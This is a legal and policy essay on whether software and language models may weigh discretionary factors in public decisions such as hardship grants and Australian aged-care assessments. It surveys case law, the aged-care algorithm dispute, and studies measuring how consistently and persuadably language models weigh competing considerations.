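Whether such a clause extends to a discretionary power depends on the wording of the clause and on the power. A clause written for a register of business names is weak evidence that the legislature wanted a computer to weigh illness against poverty. Lawyers should check which powers the clause covers, whether "decision" includes every exercise of discretion, and who may replace a wrong result.

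They should also look for powers that depend on somebody's state of mind. Under the power in *Pintarich*, for example, the commissioner may in one situation remit interest if "satisfied" that special circumstances make this fair and reasonable. A clause that treats the computer's decision as the commissioner's does not obviously mean that the commissioner was satisfied of anything. A careful drafter would cover both the decision and the state of mind, and would say whether the computer may judge what is fair and reasonable or may only apply criteria that officials have already set.

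Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, is more sceptical about automating statutory powers. Public law assumes that somebody can give clear reasons for using a power. By default, the person it holds responsible for that use is a human being who also bears political and social responsibility. Bateman argues that lawyers should doubt claims that statutory powers can be automated until algorithmic decision-making meets these standards.

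This puts the burden of proof on the authority, which seems right when it wants to use a power in a way the legislature never mentioned. The burden is heavier for some designs than for others. With the points table, the council can explain that applicant A passed by 0.1, and councillors can defend the weight of 0.5 for need. With a language model, they have no comparable explanation. But English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so the lack of an explanation would not by itself make every such decision unlawful there.

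### The United States: who sets the objective

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr give the best-known defence of machine learning against this kind of objection in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). They wrote about American constitutional law, which limits how far a public body can delegate its powers. Casale summarises their three reasons for thinking that courts would not treat the use of an algorithm like delegation to a person. The first is that an algorithm has no interests of its own and pursues whatever objective its users specify. The second is that human officials keep ultimate control over that objective. The third is that algorithms will typically serve as measuring tools, which the law already permits.

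A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2017) takes the same position, comparing machine learning to the physical devices governments have long used for weights and measurements. On this view, machine learning fits within existing law if responsible officials use it appropriately, although they should still consider the policy concerns behind the legal doctrines.

Casale replies that machine-learning systems, unlike calculators, can go beyond their instructions. They pick up correlations that nobody intended, and may keep changing their internal settings after officials start to use them. Only the point about unintended correlations applies to a model whose settings are fixed before use.

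A more basic objection is that an objective may not determine how to trade one factor against another. Suppose officials want hardship grants to prevent both evictions and hospital admissions, and there is money for one more grant. A system predicts how much the grant would reduce each risk for two new applicants, D and E:

| | Reduction in risk of eviction | Reduction in risk of hospital admission |
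|---|---|---|
| Applicant D | 30 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Applicant E | 10 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

Both grants serve the stated objective. To choose between them, somebody has to decide how many hospital admissions, v, are as bad as one eviction, and even perfectly accurate predictions cannot settle that. The grant to D is worth 30v + 5 and the grant to E is worth 10v + 20, so D should get the money if v is above 0.75 and E should get it if v is below.

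Coglianese and Lehr's argument is therefore strongest when officials have to give the system a single quantity to maximise. To do this they must choose v, and once they have, the system's task looks much more like measurement. The argument is weaker if an engineer leaves v at 1 because that is the software's default. D would then get the grant without any official having decided that evictions and hospital admissions are equally bad.

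With a language model, nobody has to choose v. Officials can tell it to "prevent evictions and hospital admissions" and get a fluent recommendation for D or E. They control the objective in that they wrote the instruction, but the model supplies the trade-off. A lawyer relying on Coglianese and Lehr should therefore ask for the document in which an official set the trade-off, not just a statement of aims.

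American disputes over grants also raise the question of who decided. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) issued an opinion in two cases about National Endowment for the Humanities grants. The American Council of Learned Societies, the American Historical Association and the Modern Language Association brought one. The Authors Guild and seven individual grantees brought the other, and the individuals also sued on behalf of a proposed class of people in a similar position.

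The plaintiffs sued the endowment and its acting chairman, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and its acting administrator, and two other people, Nate Cavanaugh and Justin Fox. When two public bodies are involved in ending a grant, a court may have to establish which of them made the decision before it considers any software. If staff used a chatbot to select the grants, the legal authority of the person typing the questions matters as much as the quality of the answers. An agency head who has the power to end grants cannot show that they used it merely by producing a list that someone else generated.

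The evidence needed is the instructions given to the chatbot, its answers, and any record of what the responsible official considered afterwards. The wording of the instructions is especially important. If staff ask whether a project mentions a particular subject, the chatbot is only sorting documents, and an official can check its work. If they ask whether the project deserves public money, the chatbot has to weigh scholarly merit, cost and public benefit, and the delegation problem becomes much more serious.

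### Consent as another source of authority

Private arbitration is different because the arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. Two companies therefore have much more freedom to choose an unusual decision-maker, such as the AI arbitrator offered by the American Arbitration Association. Their contract and the rules it adopts should establish whether the software or a person makes the final award. If the companies don't like how the system might weigh delay against poor workmanship, they can refuse to use it or agree on weights beforehand.

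An applicant for a hardship grant has no such bargaining power, and may have nowhere else to go for money. She can tick a box on the application form to let a model read her medical records, but even her genuine consent cannot give the council a power to delegate that the legislature withheld. Her consent also does not cover the other applicants competing for the same money.

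## Choosing between fixed and case-by-case weights

When the law lets software do some of the weighing, an authority must still decide how much the weights may vary between applicants. Courts in England and the United States have let officials apply general rules even when a statute calls for judgement. English courts insist that someone remain willing to make an exception, while American courts look more closely at what the legislature wanted officials to decide case by case.

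### Policies with room for exceptions

In the 1960s the Board of Trade, a British government department, had discretion to give firms grants for new equipment. Its policy was to refuse grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders, but each cost only about £20, so the Board refused it a grant. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the policy in *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971). Lord Reid accepted that an authority that handles many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule. He had no objection, provided the authority was always willing to listen to "anyone with something new to say".

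A council with a points table is in much the same position. It may refuse most people who fall below its pass mark, but someone with the power to depart from the table must read the letter from the woman raising two orphaned grandchildren. A comment box on the form is not enough if the clerk who reads it cannot change the result. The council does not have to give her an oral hearing, and it may still refuse her after considering her letter.

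The terminally ill applicant is less obviously saying something new, because the council already knows that he scored 10 for health. He could point out that the scale stops at 10, so he gets the same score as someone with a severe but stable illness. The council should consider this argument about the table itself.

Viscount Dilhorne, another of the judges, thought it somewhat pointless for the Board to consider applications that its policy bound it to reject. The duty can become a formality. If a council received 5,000 applications and never made an exception, a court might reasonably doubt that it was listening to applicants. But the duty only requires the council to provide a route to an exception, so it need not work out a new balance for every applicant.

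### Questions that a rule can settle

Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid, claimed American disability benefits because of a bad back and high blood pressure. Under the statute, someone who can no longer do their old job qualifies only if their age, education and work experience also prevent them from doing other work in the national economy. Officials used to ask job experts about individual claimants, and critics complained that similar people got different answers. In 1978 the government replaced much of this testimony with a grid. An official looks up the claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience in the grid to find whether the claimant is "disabled" or "not disabled".

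The US Supreme Court upheld the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The statute called for individual decisions, but the government could settle once, by regulation, which jobs exist in the national economy, because the answer does not change from one claimant to the next. Campbell's own abilities still had to be decided on the evidence at her hearing, where she could also argue that the grid did not describe her accurately.

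The grid is a varying-weight formula in the form of a table, and anyone can look up the result. The weight it gives to age depends on how much work the claimant can still do. Campbell was in her early fifties, with limited education and no skilled work experience, and she lost because she could still do light work. She would have won at 55, or at 50 if she had been fit only for sedentary work.

The Supreme Court found a limit to this method in *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990). Officials gave disability benefits to children only if the child's condition matched or equalled an entry on an official list. Adults who failed to match the list could still have an individual assessment, but children could not. The court held that this was unlawful because the statute covered any child whose condition was comparable in severity to one that would disable an adult.

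The court in *Lopez v. Davis* (2001) reached the opposite result. A statute provided that the prison authorities "may" shorten the sentence of a nonviolent prisoner who completes drug treatment, and the authorities excluded everyone whose offence had involved a gun. The court allowed this because Congress had not clearly denied them the power to settle such matters by a general rule. An English court would probably have asked whether the authorities were willing to listen to a prisoner with an unusual case.

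These cases suggest a test: did the legislature want somebody to weigh the factors for each person? A council can apply this test to each part of its decision separately. The severity of an applicant's illness plainly calls for individual assessment. How much illness should count relative to need looks more like the question about jobs in *Campbell*, because it is the same question for everyone. But the answer is a value judgement that nobody can look up, and the legislature may have left the factors unranked so that officials would judge each combination as it arose.

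A statutory power to prescribe criteria by regulation suggests that fixed weights are acceptable, while a phrase in a statute such as "in all the circumstances of the case" suggests that they are not. The hardship statute contains neither. In England, the council could adopt its points table as a policy and hear requests for exceptions. An American agency with a similar statute would have a fair argument for a binding table if it properly adopted the table as a regulation.

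### Australia's aged care tool

Australian law now leaves officials almost no room to weigh the factors when they decide how much home care an older person gets. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision, but since 1 November 2025 the delegate has had to accept the result produced by software called the Integrated Assessment Tool.

An assessor first interviews the older person, for up to three hours in a complex case, and enters the answers. Officials told a Senate inquiry that assessors did about 24 per cent of these interviews by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Depending on the case, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinical tests for matters such as mobility, cognition and depression.

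An algorithm then turns the answers into a funding class. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight classes of ongoing support, each with a quarterly budget, and higher classes are for people who need more care. Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* describe three layers in the calculation:

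1. what the person can and cannot do
2. how well the person's existing help meets those needs
3. "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others with similar abilities and a similar level of help

The third layer consists of regression equations that compare people with others who are similar on the first two layers, so the effective weight of a compounding factor probably depends on the person's other answers. If so, the tool is a varying-weight formula. The department insists that the tool is rule-based and not artificial intelligence (HelloCare, 2025).

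Assessors can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan once the class is known. A note about two orphaned grandchildren could therefore change how an older person spends the budget but not its size.

The government originally planned to let assessors adjust the result, as a departmental guide of May 2025 set out. The manual for the November launch confined overrides to recommendations for residential care and for certain short-term or transitional programs. It told assessors not to use an override to move someone from, say, class 3 to class 4. The override button remained in the software, with a prompt for a reason each time, and the department planned to watch for uses that broke the new guidance. When Senator David Pocock asked what the delegates were for, the official Julia Atkinson answered, "The decision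 taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm". The delegate also confirms that the answers describe the person accurately.

If a British minister had done this under a statute like the one in *British Oxygen*, it would have been a clear case of fettering. In Australia that argument would probably fail. The Aged Care Act requires delegates to classify people by the criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe, and the department reads section 81-10 of the rules as allowing no other class, which leaves the delegate no discretion to fetter.

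The third layer may be more open to challenge. One official noted in an email that the rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations. If the Act requires prescribed criteria, a court could ask whether equations kept outside the rules count as prescribed, which may depend on how the rules refer to them.

### The government's case and its critics

The government's main argument is that the old system treated similar people differently. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the inquiry that people with similar clinical needs had received vastly different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, officials approved 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at the highest of the four old levels, but up to 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Older or sicker populations might explain part of that gap, but hardly all of it. Pugh also cited A$4 billion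 in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had been getting more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because a shortage of care workers could also leave funds unspent.

Because money is limited, a generous assessor in one town leaves less for people elsewhere. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, denied that the algorithm replaces assessors, on the grounds that it relies on what they enter. In *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, Egan (2026) reports that Rae stressed the word "consistency" in Parliament. Consistency is a real benefit, and critics who want the override back must accept some inconsistency with it.

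The government's case that the formula was ready to be final is weaker. The department relied on a trial that produced 22,002 assessments in 2023. Taylor Fry, the consultancy that reviewed the trial, considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding decisions. Its remit did not cover whether the system could work without a human decision-maker. It found that assessors had used three of the clinical tests, including the depression scale, in under 3 per cent of cases, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors then used the tool for 16 months before its result became binding, but the department changed the algorithm during that time. Senators later heard that nobody had trialled the final version, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power* (2026).

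Requests for review rose from 170 in the whole of 2024–25 to 989 in the first five months, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by opposition politician David Batt MP. That is a rise from about 14 a month to about 198. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if it kept assessing people at the same pace, only about 1.2 per cent of them asked for a review. The government treats the low rate as evidence that the tool works. According to HelloCare, others in the sector reply that older people and their families find the review process hard to use.

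The outcomes are more troubling, although they cover few people. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 requests. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, lists 92 decisions affirmed, 132 varied or set aside, 215 requests withdrawn by applicants and 102 with no legal standing. The remaining 65 have no stated outcome. Applicants succeeded in 59 per cent of the 224 requests that clearly ended in a decision for one side or the other. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so this percentage is a poor guide to the error rate across all assessments. Some of the changed decisions may also have come from correcting an answer and rerunning the same formula.

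Each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* warns that errors can compound when a formula combines the tests. It adds that no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people need.

In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department explained it better. A year earlier, an official had written that it was not a black box, since experts could examine it. Both may be right, because a formula that experts could read is still opaque to an applicant who has never seen it. The department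 published information about the algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether that information would let outsiders reproduce a result.

The Ombudsman objected that assessors could not correct the formula's result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision in such cases or where the result was not in the person's best interests. The Ombudsman did not test whether the classes were clinically correct or count how often they were wrong, so nobody has yet shown that the formula does worse on average than the assessors it constrains.

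### Repairs to the tool

The government has so far preferred narrower changes. In early June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool's results had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently they needed help. Systems of fixed rules usually adapt this way, with someone adding a rule after noticing that the existing ones treat a group badly. People with other rare, fast-moving diseases have to wait until someone notices the same problem for them.

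An escalation pathway for complex cases followed in mid-2026. Assessors can use it to change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the class. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of the formula should report in the first half of that year.

The opposition's bill, which Senator Anne Ruston introduced in June, would go further. It would let assessors vary a result they considered wrong in their clinical judgement, and would require decision notices to explain how the tool and professional judgement had each contributed. Anyone assessed since November 2025 who thought their result inaccurate could have a new assessment. According to a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in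 the House of Representatives. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee was still calling at the end of November for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm.

### Equal treatment, predictability and fit

The Australian dispute resembles what happened to bail in Harris County, Texas. The county once used a rigid schedule that tied release to whether a defendant could pay, and it jailed large numbers of poor people. A legal settlement in 2019 gave magistrates more discretion over the more serious misdemeanours. Manchanda and colleagues found that most magistrates follow simple rules of their own, and looked for cases in which those rules conflict. For defendants aged 24 or under, their models of two magistrates, numbers 4 and 9, gave opposite answers 94 per cent of the time, so a young defendant's release could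 depend on which magistrate was on duty.

So each judge behaved like a different algorithm. A single published table, even a fairly crude one, would treat defendants more equally than 21 private tables. It would also repeat any mistake in every case, as the old schedule did. Applying one formula to everyone can still discriminate. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) warns that patterns in data can produce unequal results even when a tool does not use a protected characteristic.

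The bail study also shows where points tables fail. Some of the decisions that fitted no simple rule depended on details that the county's database did not record. Two men charged with the same class of family assault looked alike in the data, but the magistrate released only one of them because the violence described at the other's hearing was much worse. A points table built on that database would have had to treat the two men alike. A language model given the hearing notes could take the difference into account, but nobody would know in advance how much weight it would give to the violence.

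Predictability depends on publication as well as on fixed weights. Older Australians got a uniform formula in November 2025, but for most of its first year they could not work out their class from what the department had published. A formula with varying weights, such as the disability grid, can be fully predictable if the authority publishes it. With case-by-case weighting, an applicant can at best try a similar case on the same model and hope that the official's version gives the same answer.

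In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that technology would remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a general objective, and machines would turn it into a specific command for each situation, called a microdirective. Lawmakers today can set a speed limit, a rule that ignores the weather, or require reasonable care, a standard that leaves drivers unsure how fast they may go. A microdirective would give a driver a specific speed limit for the road and the weather at that moment. It would provide the certainty of a rule while fitting the circumstances as closely as a standard does.

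The prediction suits driving better than hardship grants. A driver sees the command in time to obey it, whereas an applicant learns the result only after applying and cannot choose to be less ill. Casey and Niblett also assume that lawmakers can state the objective. For road safety, lawmakers might agree on how much delay to accept to avoid one injury, but the hardship statute leaves its trade-offs open.

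Applicants may game either kind of weighting. An applicant with a need score of 7 can see from a published table exactly what an 8 would be worth, which may tempt some to exaggerate. Case-by-case weighting offers no such target, but a well-written letter may do better than a plain one about the same illness, which favours applicants who can write well or get help.

Officials who cannot change a result may also alter the scores that produce it. An assessor who thinks class 4 is wrong may be tempted to record the person as a little frailer than they are. There is no evidence that Australian assessors do this, but locking the result gives them a reason to. Altered scores would spoil the data that the department uses to refine the formula. Letting assessors override the result with a written reason would at least put their disagreement on record.

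### Options in between

An authority can fix part of the balance and leave the rest open, for example by ranking the factors without giving them numerical weights. Suppose the council decides only that need counts at least as much as health, and health at least as much as past compliance. An auditor can see what this ranking settles by calculating three averages of an applicant's scores: need alone, need and health together, and all three factors. Any weights that respect the ranking and add up to 1 give a total between the lowest and highest of these averages. Applicant F, who is new, scores 5, 4 and 7, so the averages are 5, 4.5 and about 5.3, and F's total must be between 4.5 and about 5.3.

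| | Need alone | Need and health | All three | Result with a pass mark of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 8 | 5.5 | 5.7 | Depends on the weights |
| Applicant B | 9 | 8.5 | 8.3 | Passes |
| Terminally ill applicant | 4 | 7 | 6 | Depends on the weights |
| Applicant F | 5 | 4.5 | 5.3 | Fails |

The ranking of the factors is enough to decide two of the four cases. Councillors who cannot agree on whether health should have a weight of 0.3 or 0.35 might well agree on the order of the factors. Under a stricter ranking, health would count only when two applicants tied on need, but few councillors would accept that after seeing its effect on the terminally ill applicant.

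Caps and floors limit how much or how little a factor can count. The council could cap the weight of compliance at 0.2, so that a bad record never lowers anyone's total by more than 2 points. It could also give health a weight of at least 0.4 whenever its score is 9 or 10. The terminally ill applicant would then get 6.4 and pass. The drawback is that totals jump at the threshold. For someone who scores 4 on the other two factors, moving from 8 to 9 on health would raise the total from 5.2 to 6.0, and doctors would soon learn that the threshold was 9.

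The council could leave more room for discretion by publishing ranges, such as 0.4 to 0.6 for need, 0.2 to 0.4 for health and 0.1 to 0.3 for compliance. An official would choose weights within those ranges and record the choice. The council could even let a language model propose the weights while ordinary software does the arithmetic. The minimum weight for health would stop the model from ignoring illness altogether. But the model's proposal would affect the result only where different weights within the ranges lead to different results, and those are the cases that most need an official.

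The council could also keep fixed weights and give officials an override, as the Australian department first intended. This meets the English duty to listen if officials really are free to use it. The evidence on how well officials use overrides is mixed.

### The range test

Ranges are useful even if the council keeps the weights fixed. It can adopt 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then check whether an applicant's result would change if each weight moved by up to 0.1 while the three still added up to 1. If it would, the result depends on the exact choice of weights, and the case should go to an official.

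Applicant A does best when need gains 0.1 and health loses it:

0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.6

A does worst when the shift goes the other way:

0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.6

With three factors, the total can move up or down by up to 0.1 times the gap between the applicant's highest and lowest scores. A's total of 6.1 can therefore move by up to 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.5 in either direction.

| | Need, health, compliance | Total | Range | Next step |
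|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 8, 3, 6 | 6.1 | 5.6 to 6.6 | Official decides |
| Applicant B | 9, 8, 8 | 8.5 | 8.4 to 8.6 | Grant |
| Terminally ill applicant | 4, 10, 4 | 5.8 | 5.2 to 6.4 | Official decides |
| Applicant F | 5, 4, 7 | 5.1 | 4.8 to 5.4 | Refuse, unless F raises something new |

The test picks out people with very uneven scores as well as those near the pass mark. The terminally ill applicant is further from the pass mark than A, but his case still goes to an official because his scores are so uneven.

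The width of the range is also a policy choice. A's case goes to an official only if the weights may move by more than 0.02, and the terminally ill applicant's only if they may move by at least about 0.034. A council that wanted to save staff time could set the limit at 0.01 and send neither case to an official. It would be more defensible to ask several councillors or experienced officials to set the weights separately, before they see any applications, and make the range wide enough to cover their answers. If their weights for health differ by 0.1, the council can hardly claim that 0.3 was the only reasonable weight.

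The test detects only doubt about the weights. If F is the woman raising two grandchildren, she fails at every weighting in the range but still needs an official to read her letter. The test also misses wrong scores, which the council could check for by moving each score up or down by a point and seeing whether the result changes.

The same method works when applicants compete for money. If the council can afford two more grants, B gets one, because B scores at least 2 points more than both A and the terminally ill applicant under any weights in the range. A leads the terminally ill applicant by 0.3 points under the adopted weights, but other weights in the range can put A anywhere from 1.4 points ahead to 0.8 behind. The council's formula therefore does not settle who should get the second grant, and an official should decide and record the reasons.

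Australia's department could use a version of this for its eight classes. If small changes to the formula would move a person into the next class, the assessor could choose between the two classes and give a reason. Everyone else would keep the computer's result. This would bring back some of the variation between assessors that the government wanted to remove, but only by one class and only for people whose class was already in doubt.

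## Testing whether the weighting is consistent

The range test requires written weights. When a language model balances need, health and past compliance itself, there are no written weights to raise or lower, so an auditor has to infer the weights from the model's choices. Buyl and colleagues published a method for doing this in February 2025. They designed it for choices between pairs of chatbot answers, but a council can use it on pairs of applicants by treating each decision factor as a principle.

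### Sorting the pairs

The auditor first asks which option each principle favours on its own. There is consensus if at least one principle favours an option and none favours the other. There is conflict if two principles favour different options, and indifference if no principle favours either. The four applicants for the hardship grant form six pairs. T is the terminally ill applicant.

| Pair | Need favours | Health favours | Compliance favours | Type | Higher total in the points table |
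|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | B | Consensus | B |
| B and F | B | B | B | Consensus | B |
| A and T | A | T | A | Conflict | A |
| B and T | B | T | B | Conflict | B |
| A and F | A | F | F | Conflict | A |
| F and T | F | T | F | Conflict | T |

A consensus pair leaves nothing to balance. A model that preferred A to B would be going against every factor in the statute, and Buyl and colleagues call such a choice arbitrary:

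arbitrariness = choices against a consensus ÷ all choices on consensus pairs

Conflict pairs show which principle tends to prevail. The paper calls this supremacy:

supremacy of need over health = choices that follow need ÷ all choices where need and health conflict

The next step turns these shares into a priority weight, w, for each principle, using the same mathematics as chess ratings:

chance that need prevails over health = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w for need − w for health))

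A computer finds the weights that best fit all the observed shares. Suppose need prevails over health 70 per cent of the time, and health over compliance 80 per cent of the time. The gaps between the weights are about 0.85 and 1.39, which together imply that need will prevail over compliance about 90 per cent of the time. If the auditor observes 60 per cent instead, no single set of priority weights describes the model, and the model probably balances the priorities differently from case to case.

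The last measure compares two decision-makers:

ranking discrepancy = pairs of principles that they rank in opposite orders ÷ all pairs of principles

If an official ranks the factors as need, health, compliance, and the model ranks them as health, need, compliance, the two rankings order one of the three pairs differently, so the discrepancy is 0.33.

Priority weights ignore how far apart the applicants are, unlike the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the points table. Need and health conflict in four of the six pairs above. The points table ranks the applicant with greater need higher in three of them and the applicant with worse health higher in one, so its supremacy score for need is 0.75, although its weights never change. It ranks T above F because T is 6 points worse in health and only 1 point lower in need. A supremacy score near 0.5 could therefore come from careful weighing or from choosing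 at random. To tell which, the auditor has to run the same pair again.

### The 2025 measurements

Buyl and colleagues applied the method to two collections of human judgements about chatbot answers, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in roughly 15 to 20 per cent of pairs of answers.

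The table gives their results as percentages. Reward models are programs trained to predict which answer people will prefer. Discrepancy is the distance from the human ranking of principles. Where the table shows a range, it covers several versions of a model.

| Decision-maker | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9 | 14.4 | | |
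| Reward models | 21.0–22.9 | 13.1–18.3 | 14.3–28.4 | 15.9–36.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.1–67.3 | 48.2–50.3 | 69.0–71.2 | 51.3–51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.0–9.1 | 58.7–60.1 | 39.1–43.9 | 42.3–48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |

GPT-4o's near-zero arbitrariness is partly circular, because GPT-4o also judged what the principles favoured. A person's choice also counted as arbitrary if it contradicted GPT-4o's reading of the 21 principles, which did not come from the people who built the collections, so the 28.9 per cent probably overstates how often people chose on a whim. A council is better placed, because its officials' scores already show which applicant each factor favours, though scoring takes judgement too.

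The discrepancy figures are more useful. On one collection, DeepSeek-V3 matched human priorities no better than a random ranking would, since two random rankings differ on half of all pairs on average. On the other it matched them quite well, so a good match on housing cases would be weak evidence of a good match on medical ones. The reward models also came fairly close to human priorities, but the Llama and Mistral models trained with their help did not. A council that trains a model on its officials' past choices should therefore test the finished model instead of assuming that it has learned their priorities.

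These models are now old, and newer ones may score quite differently. The method doesn't depend on the model.

### Running the same file again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeal courts in which one judge had dissented, and summarised the facts and the best arguments for both sides. They asked three models who should win, 20 times per case, with the temperature set to zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6 per cent of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent.

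A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the models "simply weighed arguments or interests differently in different runs". This is the clearest evidence that a model's weighting can be unstable even when the case file stays the same. Only 24 cases were unstable for all three models, so one model's unstable cases do not reliably predict another's.

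Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure stability by the share of runs that give the most common answer. That can sound more reassuring than it should. Suppose a council runs A's file 100 times and the model grants it 62 times, for a stability of 62 per cent. Two further runs agree only if both grant or both refuse:

0.62 × 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.38 = 0.384 + 0.144 ≈ 0.53

Two runs agree about 53 per cent of the time, hardly more often than two coin tosses. With 100 runs, the true grant rate could plausibly be from 52 to 72 per cent, but even at 72 per cent two runs would agree only about 60 per cent of the time.

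Some newer systems are much steadier. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five "decision models", which return a choice with a probability, by sending each the same 50 comparisons twice. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so 96 per cent of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one such model five times on a set of graded answers, and about 3 per cent of its verdicts changed at least once. Luna, a language model in the same study, gave the same verdict in 71 of 82 repeated judgements. The decision model's verdicts changed only on close calls, where its average probability was within 0.1 of one half. A low overall rate of change is therefore weak evidence that a system treats borderline applicants consistently.

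### Advocacy and the order of arguments

An applicant's letter should be able to change the result, but its style should not count too much. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, measured how much advocacy matters. They had four language models write arguments for each side of 15 split decisions from courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Twenty set-ups with different models and amounts of reasoning then judged the cases.

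Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would have won about half its cases if advocacy had not affected the judge's decisions. The stronger advocate won 58 to about 70 per cent of cases on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won 63 to 90 per cent of its cases against the weakest.

Part of that advantage may be legitimate, because a better advocate may raise a point that the other missed. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. The summary helped in all eight comparisons, but only one improvement was statistically significant. Content therefore matters to some extent, but the experiment does not show how much of the rest is due to style.

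A change in the order of the arguments does not justify a different result. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates, the winner changed in 11 to 58 per cent of them. They compared this with how often each model gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments, and concluded that order had a substantial effect on almost every model.

That comparison understates ordinary variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the 11 per cent figure, gave its usual answer 92 per cent of the time. By the calculation used for A's file, two of its runs could disagree up to 15 per cent of the time even with the order unchanged, so order may not have affected it. Order does seem to have affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, which allows for at most 6 per cent disagreement, but reversing the order changed 18 per cent of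 its results.

The results for GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, show why one test is not enough. Advocacy affected it less than it affected almost any other judge, but reversing the order changed its answer 58 per cent of the time, and it changed its original answer in 82 per cent of trials when it was given an argument for one side only. Its resistance to advocacy seems to have come from being bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones rather than from independent judgment.

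### Showing the model past cases

A council might try to make a model's decisions more consistent by showing it earlier ones, as a new caseworker would look at old files. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, found that this can change the model's weighting instead. They wrote refund, warranty and claim requests under nine real policies, such as Airbnb's refund rules, and kept 65 that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They then showed the model each request with three near-copies presented as past cases, changing either the facts of those cases or their recorded decisions.

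The table gives the percentage of the new requests that DeepSeek approved. Without any past cases, it approved 51.5 per cent.

| Decision recorded for the past cases | Facts of the past cases called for approval | Facts of the past cases called for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0 | 76.7 |
| None shown | 34.6 | 58.5 |
| Deny | 6.4 | 32.1 |

Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 33.6 points in one column and 44.6 in the other, an average of 39.1. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. For example, one guest's hot water ran out after ten minutes. When the past guests had suffered far worse, such as having no running water, the model called this a minor inconvenience and refused the request all six times. It approved the same request all six times when the past complaints were trivial.

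Among six newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, three also followed the recorded decisions, with effects of 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers detected no effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. But unlabelled past cases with stronger facts reduced approvals in all six models, by 13 to 41 points. Yao and colleagues had chosen the requests as close calls for DeepSeek, so the effect sizes might differ on requests that were close calls for the other models.

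Instructions reduced the effect only partly. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions cut it from 39 points to 29, and warning it that the records might be wrong cut it to 22. A council that stores its decisions for the model to use should therefore check them for mistakes, because one wrong refusal could lead to others. It should also check whether a moderately ill applicant does worse when the stored cases all involve gravely ill people. Comparing applicants with past cases in this way might be reasonable when money is short, but the council should choose to do so deliberately.

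### Rigid application of the rules

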